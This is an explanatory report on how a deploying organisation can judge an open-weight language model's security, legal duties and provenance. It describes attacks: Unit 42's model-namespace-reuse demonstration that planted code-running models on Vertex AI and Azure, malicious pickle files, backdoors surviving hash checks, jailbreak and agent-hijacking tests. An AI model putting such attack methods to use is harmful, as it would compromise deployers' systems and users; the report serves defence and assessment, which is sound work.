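Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model is sound, meaning that it has no flaw serious enough to rule out the planned use, and then learns that researchers have widely adopted it. How much this should change the assessor's confidence depends on how often researchers adopt sound models compared with flawed ones. Suppose the probability that they adopt a model is 0.6 if it is sound and 0.5 if it is flawed, because a security flaw deters only a few of them.

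In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, about 800 are sound and 200 are flawed. Researchers adopt 480 of the sound models and 100 of the flawed ones. Because 480 of the 580 adopted models are sound, wide adoption raises the assessor's confidence that the model is sound from 80% to only about 83%. If researchers had ignored the model, confidence would have fallen to about 76%, so a lack of interest isn't very informative either.

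The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the starting odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the new odds are 4.8 to 1. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks researchers are good at avoiding flawed models would use a larger ratio. If security plays no part in researchers' choices, the ratio is 1 and adoption does not change the odds. The ratio could also be below 1, for instance if researchers prefer a model because it rarely refuses their requests.

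Small pieces of evidence from many adopters add up if the adopters chose the model independently. Ten independent groups, each with a ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about 6.2 and raise confidence to 96%. But if nine of them chose the model because the first had used it, their choices would add almost no evidence about its security. Real cases fall between these two, and the need to compare results with earlier papers makes copying more common.

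### Illegal images in a prize-winning dataset

LAION-5B is a dataset rather than a language model, but it shows how a resource can become very popular before anyone makes a crucial check. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. They had filtered the dataset automatically, including for illegal content, and acknowledged that such filters are far from perfect. They strongly recommended using it only for academic research and advised against using it for deployed applications without carefully investigating the resulting models. They also reported that Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, had already been trained on parts of it. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, gave the paper an award (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*).

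About a year later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to known child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. Thiel started looking after a tip from another researcher, according to Fortune (2023), and mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse material.

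Ordinary use was very unlikely to reveal the problem. The suspected instances made up about one link in 1.8 million, so a researcher who looked at 10,000 random images had less than a 1% chance of encountering one. Millions of people could use models trained on the dataset without learning of the problem. Finding the images required checking the dataset against lists that most researchers don't have.

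At least one user had examined LAION data more closely. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, report that Google audited a LAION dataset it had used for its Imagen model and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google decided in 2022 not to release the model. The audit concerned Google's own product, and other companies kept using LAION data. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that a dataset like this "should have been confined to a research operation", if anyone built it at all.

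LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) published a cleaned version in August 2024 and said it had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel. It called this number an upper bound on links to material those organisations knew about, because many of the links were probably dead. It also concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for data on this scale.

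### Maths results that depended on the model

Research on mathematical reasoning is a case closer to language models. In one popular training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Many researchers tested variations of the method on Alibaba's Qwen models, which were open-weight and good at maths. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) listed ten recent papers whose conclusions centred on a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

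Shao and colleagues trained language models with useless rewards in place of correct ones. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. On Llama and OLMo models, useless rewards brought little improvement and sometimes lowered scores. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the reward works.

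They also tried two published methods on other models. One rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write out computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, about 65% of its answers included such code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, that share rose to about 90%. In the later version of their paper, they attribute this to a quirk of the training algorithm, which can strengthen a model's existing tendencies when the rewards carry no information.

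Other researchers have disputed this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama but attributed it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, considers the question open and notes that random rewards have also improved models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which experimented with OLMo 2, suggests that the effect depends on what the starting model can already do.

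The assessor doesn't need to settle the cause. Ten papers that use the same model share its quirks, so they are worth much less than ten independent confirmations. These experiments measured mathematical ability, but the same problem can affect security research. If researchers test a new defence against jailbreaks only on Qwen, a bank that runs Llama can't assume the defence will work on its model. And if a leaderboard uses problems that a model has memorised, the model's rank isn't even good evidence of its ability.

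### Do many users mean many checks?

People often defend open software with the "many eyes" argument that a flaw is unlikely to stay hidden when anyone can look for it. In an earlier overview of open foundation models, CSET applied this argument to open weights. It said that more people can find and fix weaknesses, but that many lack the resources to do so and that fine-tuned versions often get less rigorous evaluation than the originals.

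A model's weights are also harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can sometimes spot a mistake by reading a line of code, but researchers have to design experiments to find out what a model's weights do. Ten thousand people could use a model to summarise documents without any of them checking its security, especially if each assumes that someone else has already done so.

A published fix also does not automatically reach the deployer's copy of a model. Miller and colleagues describe researchers in Singapore who edited certain layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models to make them resist jailbreaks better. A bank that runs the official Llama 2 would need someone on staff to know about this work and decide whether to trust the modified version.

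Still, open models have made valuable security research possible. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Miller and colleagues describe one team that used an open model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Shao and colleagues could compare several model families under identical training because the weights were available.

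LAION makes a similar argument for open datasets. Thiel could inspect LAION-5B because it was public. The private datasets behind most commercial models may have the same problem, but outsiders cannot check them. This is a strong argument for openness, but it gives less reason to trust a typical open-weight language model, because nobody outside the company can search its training data.

Researchers are probably more likely to eventually study a model's security if the model is popular. An assessor can learn far more from their findings than from how many people downloaded the model.

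### Research that does count as security evidence

A study is good evidence when the researchers tried to make the model fail in a way that matters to the deployer, and would probably have succeeded if the model were weak. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of sound models but only 20% of flawed ones pass a test of agent hijacking. Among the same 1,000 models, 720 sound ones and 40 flawed ones would pass. A pass would raise the assessor's confidence that a model is sound from 80% to about 95%, compared with 83% for wide adoption. One well-designed test can therefore be stronger evidence than a great deal of ordinary use.

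For a bank's message assistant, the most useful research would include:

- hijacking tests on the same version of the model, with similar tools and untrusted text
- attacks that make use of the downloaded weights
- tests of refusals and jailbreaks at the level of quantisation the bank will run
- attempts by an independent team to reproduce the developer's own security results

The researchers should also let the attacker adapt to the model's defences and report how many attempts were made, because a live service may face far more attempts. A study of a different version of the model can still suggest what to test, but the bank would have to run the test itself.

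Research that finds a flaw is often more useful than research that finds none. A reproducible attack on the same version shows that a weakness exists, however many people have used the model without noticing it, and the bank can then test whether its own controls would stop the attack. If a search finds no relevant tests, the assessor's only evidence is the model's popularity, and the assessor should stay close to the original 80%.

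## What do regulators expect of an organisation that deploys an open model?

Most of the law that applies to an open-weight model concerns how an organisation uses it, so a university and a bank can download the same file and take on very different duties. The developer's licence gives the bank little protection. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides software "as is", without warranties. A bank that downloads the model has no contract under which it could demand documents, fixes or compensation. Its regulator will still expect someone to be accountable for the system, and normally that can only be the bank. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reported on guidance urging organisations to add their own safety controls.

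### Where research ends under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption depends on purpose rather than the type of institution, so a company laboratory can qualify. The university's refusal study should qualify, because the group built its test system only for research. But if the admissions office used the same weights to rank applicants, the exemption would not apply, and the university would be running a high-risk system, the Act's term for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and education, where a mistake can seriously damage someone's prospects.

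A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A bank can therefore test an assistant on invented messages without the Act applying. A trial with 500 real customers isn't exempt, even if the bank calls it research. Other laws still apply under both exemptions. For example, a researcher who gives a model real patients' letters has to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

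### What the open-source relief leaves out

The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans also apply to open-source systems.

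The other relief is for developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under an open licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The relief does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

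For a bank, this relief is a mixed blessing, because the information pack is exactly what its assessor would like to read.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, complained that the Act left "free and open-source" unclear. If the term required published training data, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would not qualify, and their developers might stop releasing them. If published weights were enough, highly capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. Two months later the European Commission issued guidelines that fall between these readings. Developers do not have to publish their training data, but a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or imposes extra conditions on users above a certain size. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so under the guidelines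 Llama does not appear to be open source for the purposes of the Act.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights before using the system.

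These duties assume that a provider has written instructions. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and a model card, but it has not built a credit-scoring system. A bank that builds one around Qwen becomes the provider, and must supply the risk management, technical documentation, data quality evidence, security testing and conformity assessment that it would otherwise expect from a vendor. The Act requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and help they will give. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, but a bank that has only downloaded the model seems unlikely to get such an agreement.

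An organisation also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The bank's message assistant is not high-risk while it answers questions and freezes cards, but it would become high-risk if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft.

Fine-tuning can also make the bank the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the threshold for that model is about 5.2 trillion tokens. A bank that fine-tunes it on 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, about one hundred-thousandth of that amount.

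| What the bank does | Its role under the Act | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a message assistant on an open-weight model | Provider and deployer of a system that is not high-risk | Must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Buys a finished credit-scoring system | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversight, monitoring, logs and a rights assessment |
| Builds its own credit scoring on an open-weight model | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | All of the deployer's duties plus the provider's |
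| Fine-tunes the model on its own conversations | Not a model provider | No extra duties at the level of the model |
| Retrains it with over a third of the original computation and publishes the result | Provider of a general-purpose model | Must document the modification, unless the open-source relief applies |

The high-risk rules would have applied to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. The Act's general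 start date of 2 August 2026 and the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery. A bank that builds a credit system today has about a year to collect its evidence, some of which is much easier to record during development than to reconstruct later.

### American bank guidance that leaves out language models

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 supervisory letter that American banks had used for "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on a flawed or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover the message assistant. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is not enforceable,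 though regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the government's new term for AI. The OCC suggests grading each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based program that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Grading by use suits open-weight models well, because the same weights could be used to start payments or to draft documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out that the framework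 does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

Banks should nevertheless expect examiners to ask about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that examiners had begun to do so during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that federal regulators said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

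Until then, the April guidance is still a useful template. The OCC wants its examiners to supplement existing model risk practices, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators tell banks to let their own risk practices guide the controls on excluded systems. The guidance's section on models from outside suppliers lists what a bank should understand, and the table compares that list with what a typical open-weight download provides.

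| What the bank should understand | What the download usually provides | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture and size, sometimes with a technical report | A description of the whole system, including filters and tools |
| Development data | A broad description at best | A written record of what is missing, and tests for problems it might hide |
| Conceptual soundness | Little about why the model suits banking | Comparisons with other models on the bank's own task |
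| Performance | The developer's benchmark scores | Tests on realistic customer messages, including hostile ones |
| Performance over time | Nothing, since the developer cannot monitor the bank's copy | Logs, limits and a person who acts when the system breaches them |
| Customisation | At most, the name of the base model | Reasons and test results for every change, including quantisation |

Closed models have some of the same gaps. The regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, and they accept that for some models, comparing results with other models is more practical than examining the theory behind them. A bank can run such comparisons more freely on a model whose weights it holds, but it has no vendor to question.

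The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the project and have enough standing to change it. That is hard to arrange if the only people at the bank who understand the model are the engineers who chose it. Banks should also assess risks that several models share. If five departments build tools on the same Qwen release, one flaw in it could affect all of them, and approving each tool separately might never reveal this.

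A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but the regulators allow urgent exceptions if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. A bank might need one to replace a flawed version quickly.

### DORA and the missing supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology providers. Each contract must state, among other things, where the provider processes data, how it will help after an incident and how the firm can end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also have the right to inspect the provider and a tested exit plan.

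DORA defines technology services as those a provider supplies on an ongoing basis. A developer that posted the model's weights on Hugging Face and has no further dealings with the bank is probably not providing such a service, so the register may have no entry for the weights. It would have an entry for the cloud company whose processors run the model. If the bank instead buys hosted access to the same model, the host is a technology provider and has to accept the required contract terms.

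A bank that hosts an open model itself still has to list it among its technology assets, protect it, test it and report major incidents. The model card won't satisfy a supervisor on any of these duties, because they concern the bank's own systems. DORA's examples of suitable tests include analyses of open-source software and, where feasible, reviews of source code. Engineers can apply both to the inference software, but they cannot review billions of weights in the same way. Exit planning is easier with an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw the bank's copy, so the bank mainly has to show that it could run the model on another company's machines.

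### Patient data in hospitals

Health care rules distinguish more clearly between a model's developer and the people who handle patients' records. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with most outside companies that handle identifiable patient data on its behalf. A developer that only published weights receives no patient data, so the hospital needs no such agreement with it. The hospital does need one with a cloud company that stores the records, even if the records are encrypted and the company has no key.

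HIPAA also requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic patient records, controls on who can see them, and activity logs. After a leak, investigators are likely to ask for the risk analysis first. An open model's documentation can supply a few facts for this analysis, such as the model's exact version and the software it needs, but not which staff could read the prompts or how long the hospital kept them. In the EU, the GDPR similarly requires a contract with any company that processes data for the hospital, and an impact assessment where the risk to patients is high.

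These rules also apply to laboratory research. To use patient records under HIPAA, researchers generally need the patients' authorisation or a review board's waiver, unless the hospital has removed identifying details. The university's refusal study avoids these requirements because its prompts are public. If the group replaced them with real discharge letters, it would take on many of the hospital's duties, even if nobody outside the laboratory used the system.

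### When the software is a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A tool that tidies up appointment letters is generally not a device, but one that recommends a drug dose may well be. American law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition is difficult to meet with confidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

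The maker of a medical device has to show that it is safe and works for its intended patients. For devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, the US Food and Drug Administration also requires a plan for dealing with new security flaws and a list of software components, including open-source ones. The model developer's general benchmark scores are a poor substitute for clinical evidence, because a model might answer medical exam questions correctly and still misread the abbreviations in one hospital's notes.

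Medical device makers have long dealt with poorly documented components. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance". It covers general-purpose software that wasn't developed for a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. The maker has to specify what the component must do, what it needs to run, and which published faults could cause harm. An open-weight model fits the category quite well, except that developers rarely publish a proper list of a model's known faults. The maker can at least keep the version it tested for as long as the device is in use.

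In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body to review it before sale. Hospitals can build devices for their own patients under lighter rules, but they have to document the design and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model might use this route, but if it then sells the tool to another hospital, it has to follow the same rules as any other manufacturer.

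A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial device is liable for defects the software introduces.

### CISA's advice to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, published a guide to open-source software on 30 July 2026, after two presidential orders called for such advice. CISA considers open-source software no more or less risky than other software, but sees an advantage in being able to inspect the code instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* reports that CISA suggests judging a project by its code, its community, how its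 leaders run it and the security of its default settings.

CISA has less confidence in AI systems described as open source than in other open-source software. Its reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, is that open-source licences for AI do not require enough transparency to evaluate whether the software is trustworthy. CISA recommends that agencies first find out whether they can learn enough about the training data and the training process. If they can't, it recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing its risks more strictly, as Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so this stricter treatment would usually apply.

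The rule is sensible because it gives a model no credit just for being called "open". But it may undervalue access to the weights, which lets an agency run tests that a closed model's provider might forbid or be unable to support. The guide's recommendations are for federal civilian agencies, and a private bank has no duty to follow them. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open-source work, praised the guide's advice on deploying unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

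### The House investigation of three companies

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on Homeland Security and on competition with China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report of 20 November presents case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could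 switch most other uses almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so an audit of invoices alone would not have found these models.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

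The chairmen reached five main findings:

- Chinese open-weight models are in wide use in the American economy, and that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In a ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
- Much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers comes from copying the outputs of American models.
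- The Chinese government supports open release in order to make other countries dependent.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence for these findings concerns several different threats. The House Homeland Security Committee cites breaches at large South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a serious concern under a release threat model, but they give a bank no reason to avoid using DeepSeek in its own customer service. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other models, including some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but they are weak evidence about the security of Airbnb's copy. According to IANS,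 the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company hosts the model on American servers.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and create a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure (Bot Mutiny and Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so a ban could affect a bank's assistant, depending on how Congress or an agency defined "high-risk functions".

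None of this is law, because a committee report cannot bind a company. Bot Mutiny, which read about 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken a law. Existing restrictions are narrower. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to keep DeepSeek's AI off Pentagon systems. Z.ai, which the committees call Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts what Americans may export to the company but does not in itself forbid them to run its published weights.

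### Is the country of origin a good guide to security?

Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so the criticism it reports carries little weight. There is a better argument against judging a model by its country of origin, and much of the evidence for it comes from American sources.

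Models from one country can differ a great deal, as CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models suggested, so "Chinese" is a crude label even where the average is poor. A company with a policy of buying only from American vendors could also have approved Composer 2 without learning that its base model came from Moonshot. The same policy would not catch an American model that a stranger had altered and uploaded again. Anyone can test published weights, wherever the developer is based, so an assessor often has better evidence than the developer's nationality.

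The chairmen's strongest reply is that tests can miss problems. They point to research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A tester who did not think to include such topics would have missed this. An assessor has to rely partly on trust in the developer for anything the tests do not cover, so it matters which government can pressure that developer. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. American developers also face pressure from their government, but an American power company has less reason to fear it.

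The weight a deployer should give to a model's origin therefore depends on the adversaries in its threat model. A defence contractor or grid operator has to consider a hostile state willing to wait years for an opportunity, and can reasonably reject a developer under that state's control without proof of a flaw. A restaurant chain whose chatbot reads out the menu has little reason to consider such an attacker. A bank falls between these cases and may reach different decisions for its payment systems and its staff handbook.

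A model's origin also matters apart from security, because a future ban could force a company to replace the model at short notice. DoorDash's estimate of six months gives an idea of the work involved. A bank could sensibly turn down Qwen for that reason alone, but it would still have to test whichever model it chose instead.

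## How can an assessor establish where a model came from?

A ban or policy based on a model's origin works only if the deployer can find out that origin. Establishing provenance, the documented origin of a model and of every later change to it, involves answering four questions. The evidence gets weaker from the first question to the last.

| Question | Best available evidence | How far it can be trusted |
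|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer published? | A matching cryptographic hash or a digital signature | Almost completely, if the assessor has the developer's real hash or key |
| Who controls the account it came from? | A link from the developer's own website | On the day of the check, since accounts can change hands |
| What was it derived from? | The developer's statement, plus a statistical comparison with known models | Fairly well for ordinary fine-tunes, less for heavily altered models |
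| What was it trained on? | The developer's description | Very little, because outsiders can seldom check it |

A bank can hold a perfect copy of a file from a genuine account and still not know whose model is underneath.

### What a matching hash proves

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository with a history of changes, and each saved state, called a commit, has its own identifier. Software that requests a model by name alone normally gets the newest version. If the bank's engineers "pin" the download to one commit, they get the same files in June as they did in January.

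The engineers can then compare the cryptographic hash of their copy with the one the developer published. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or 810 gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

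A matching hash proves that the bank's file is identical to the published one, which rules out a damaged download and tampering in transit. But someone who takes over the developer's account can replace both the file and the hash, so the bank should get the reference hash by a second route, such as the developer's own website.

A match also doesn't rule out changes made before the file was published. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes this point about datasets and models in guidance it issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. Hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source, so a backdoor already in the developer's file would pass the check.

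When hashes don't match, the engineers learn only that something differs. A quantised copy and a sabotaged copy both have different hashes from the original, even though the quantised copy is nearly the same model. The check also covers only the files they hash, so if they hash the weights but forget the chat template, they could miss a change in how the model receives the bank's instructions.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, even if the bank got it from a third party. The assessor still needs a reliable way to confirm that the public key belongs to the developer, and anyone who steals the private key can sign files as the developer.

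If the developer hasn't signed the release, the bank can sign its own approved copy and set its servers to reject everything else. This protects the model between approval and use, but it won't make up for a bad choice of source. The Australian guidance similarly recommends a registry of the specific versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

### Repository names that change hands

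A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. When the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the original research on this problem, which it calls "model namespace reuse".

If a laboratory deletes its Hugging Face account, software that requests its model will fail, which at least alerts the engineers. A stranger can then register the old name and upload a different model for that software to download. The danger is harder to notice if the laboratory transferred the model to a new owner before deleting the account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address and the software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's file without any interruption.

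Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Its catalogue still listed several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computer. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it, a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

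Google had marked these models with a green tick, which meant it had verified that they could run on Vertex AI. A customer could easily mistake the tick for a statement about who made the models. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They show that the route worked on two major platforms, but not how often criminals use it. Palo Alto Networks sells security assessments and so benefits from alarming findings, but its researchers did gain access, and Google changed its practice in response.

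Pinning gives good protection here because a stranger's new repository won't contain the commit the bank asked for, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong file. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 also recommends scanning and verifying a model, then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls. It advises searching the organisation's code for model names, which can appear in default settings and comments.

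To check who owns a Hugging Face account, the assessor should follow the link from the developer's official website, because a search on Hugging Face may lead to an account with a similar name. If an old address redirects to a new one, the assessor should find out whether anyone still holds the old account.

### Files that run code when they load

Weights are numbers, but some of the file formats that store them can also contain code. The best known is pickle, a Python format that many older model files use. Opening a pickle file can run any code its author put there, before the model generates any text. Safetensors, a newer format, contains only the blocks of numbers and a header that lists them, so the file has no code to run.

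The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend formats that can't execute code, or a loading mode that accepts only weights, and say these options rarely have significant downsides. They cite 2025 research showing that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the bank can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and record the hashes of both files.

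The rest of the repository can still contain harmful code. Some models with an unusual architecture come with their own Python files, which the loading software runs if the user permits it. Engineers are likely to allow this when the model won't load otherwise. The Australian guidance also warns of malicious code in installation scripts and preprocessing steps, and the chat template is a small program too. The bank should review all of these as it would any software from an unknown source, and pin them along with the weights.

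A safe format protects the machine that loads the model. It has no bearing on what the model will write.

### Tracing a model's parents

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and many of the models are altered versions of others. They include fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges, which combine the weights of several models, often as a weighted average. Hugging Face has a field for naming a parent model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that it is optional and that nobody verifies the entry. The paper cites an earlier study which found that more than 60% of models documented no parent, though some of those will be original models.

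When researchers find a flaw in a base model, a deployer needs to know whether their own model descends from it, because any descendant may share the flaw. Further training usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative tends to resemble its parent, which can help an assessor trace its origin.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses the resemblance between a model and its parent and needs no access to the weights. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester also counts how often the suspect agrees with a set of these "control" models. The test links the suspect to a parent only if the two agree significantly more often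 than the suspect agrees with any control.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 610 and with the closest control on 480. If the true agreement rates were equal, the two counts would typically differ by about 22. The gap of 130 is nearly six times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. A gap of 20 would not be evidence of a link, because chance alone often produces one that large.

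Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models and report 90–95% precision (5 to 10 of every 100 links it found were wrong) and 80–90% recall (it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real derivatives). Precision depends on the share of tested models that are derivatives, so a bank with a different mix would get a different figure. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

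Some errors come from the method itself. Two independently trained medical models may agree because the subject allows little variation in answers. Controls that are too unlike the possible parent can make ordinary similarity look suspicious.

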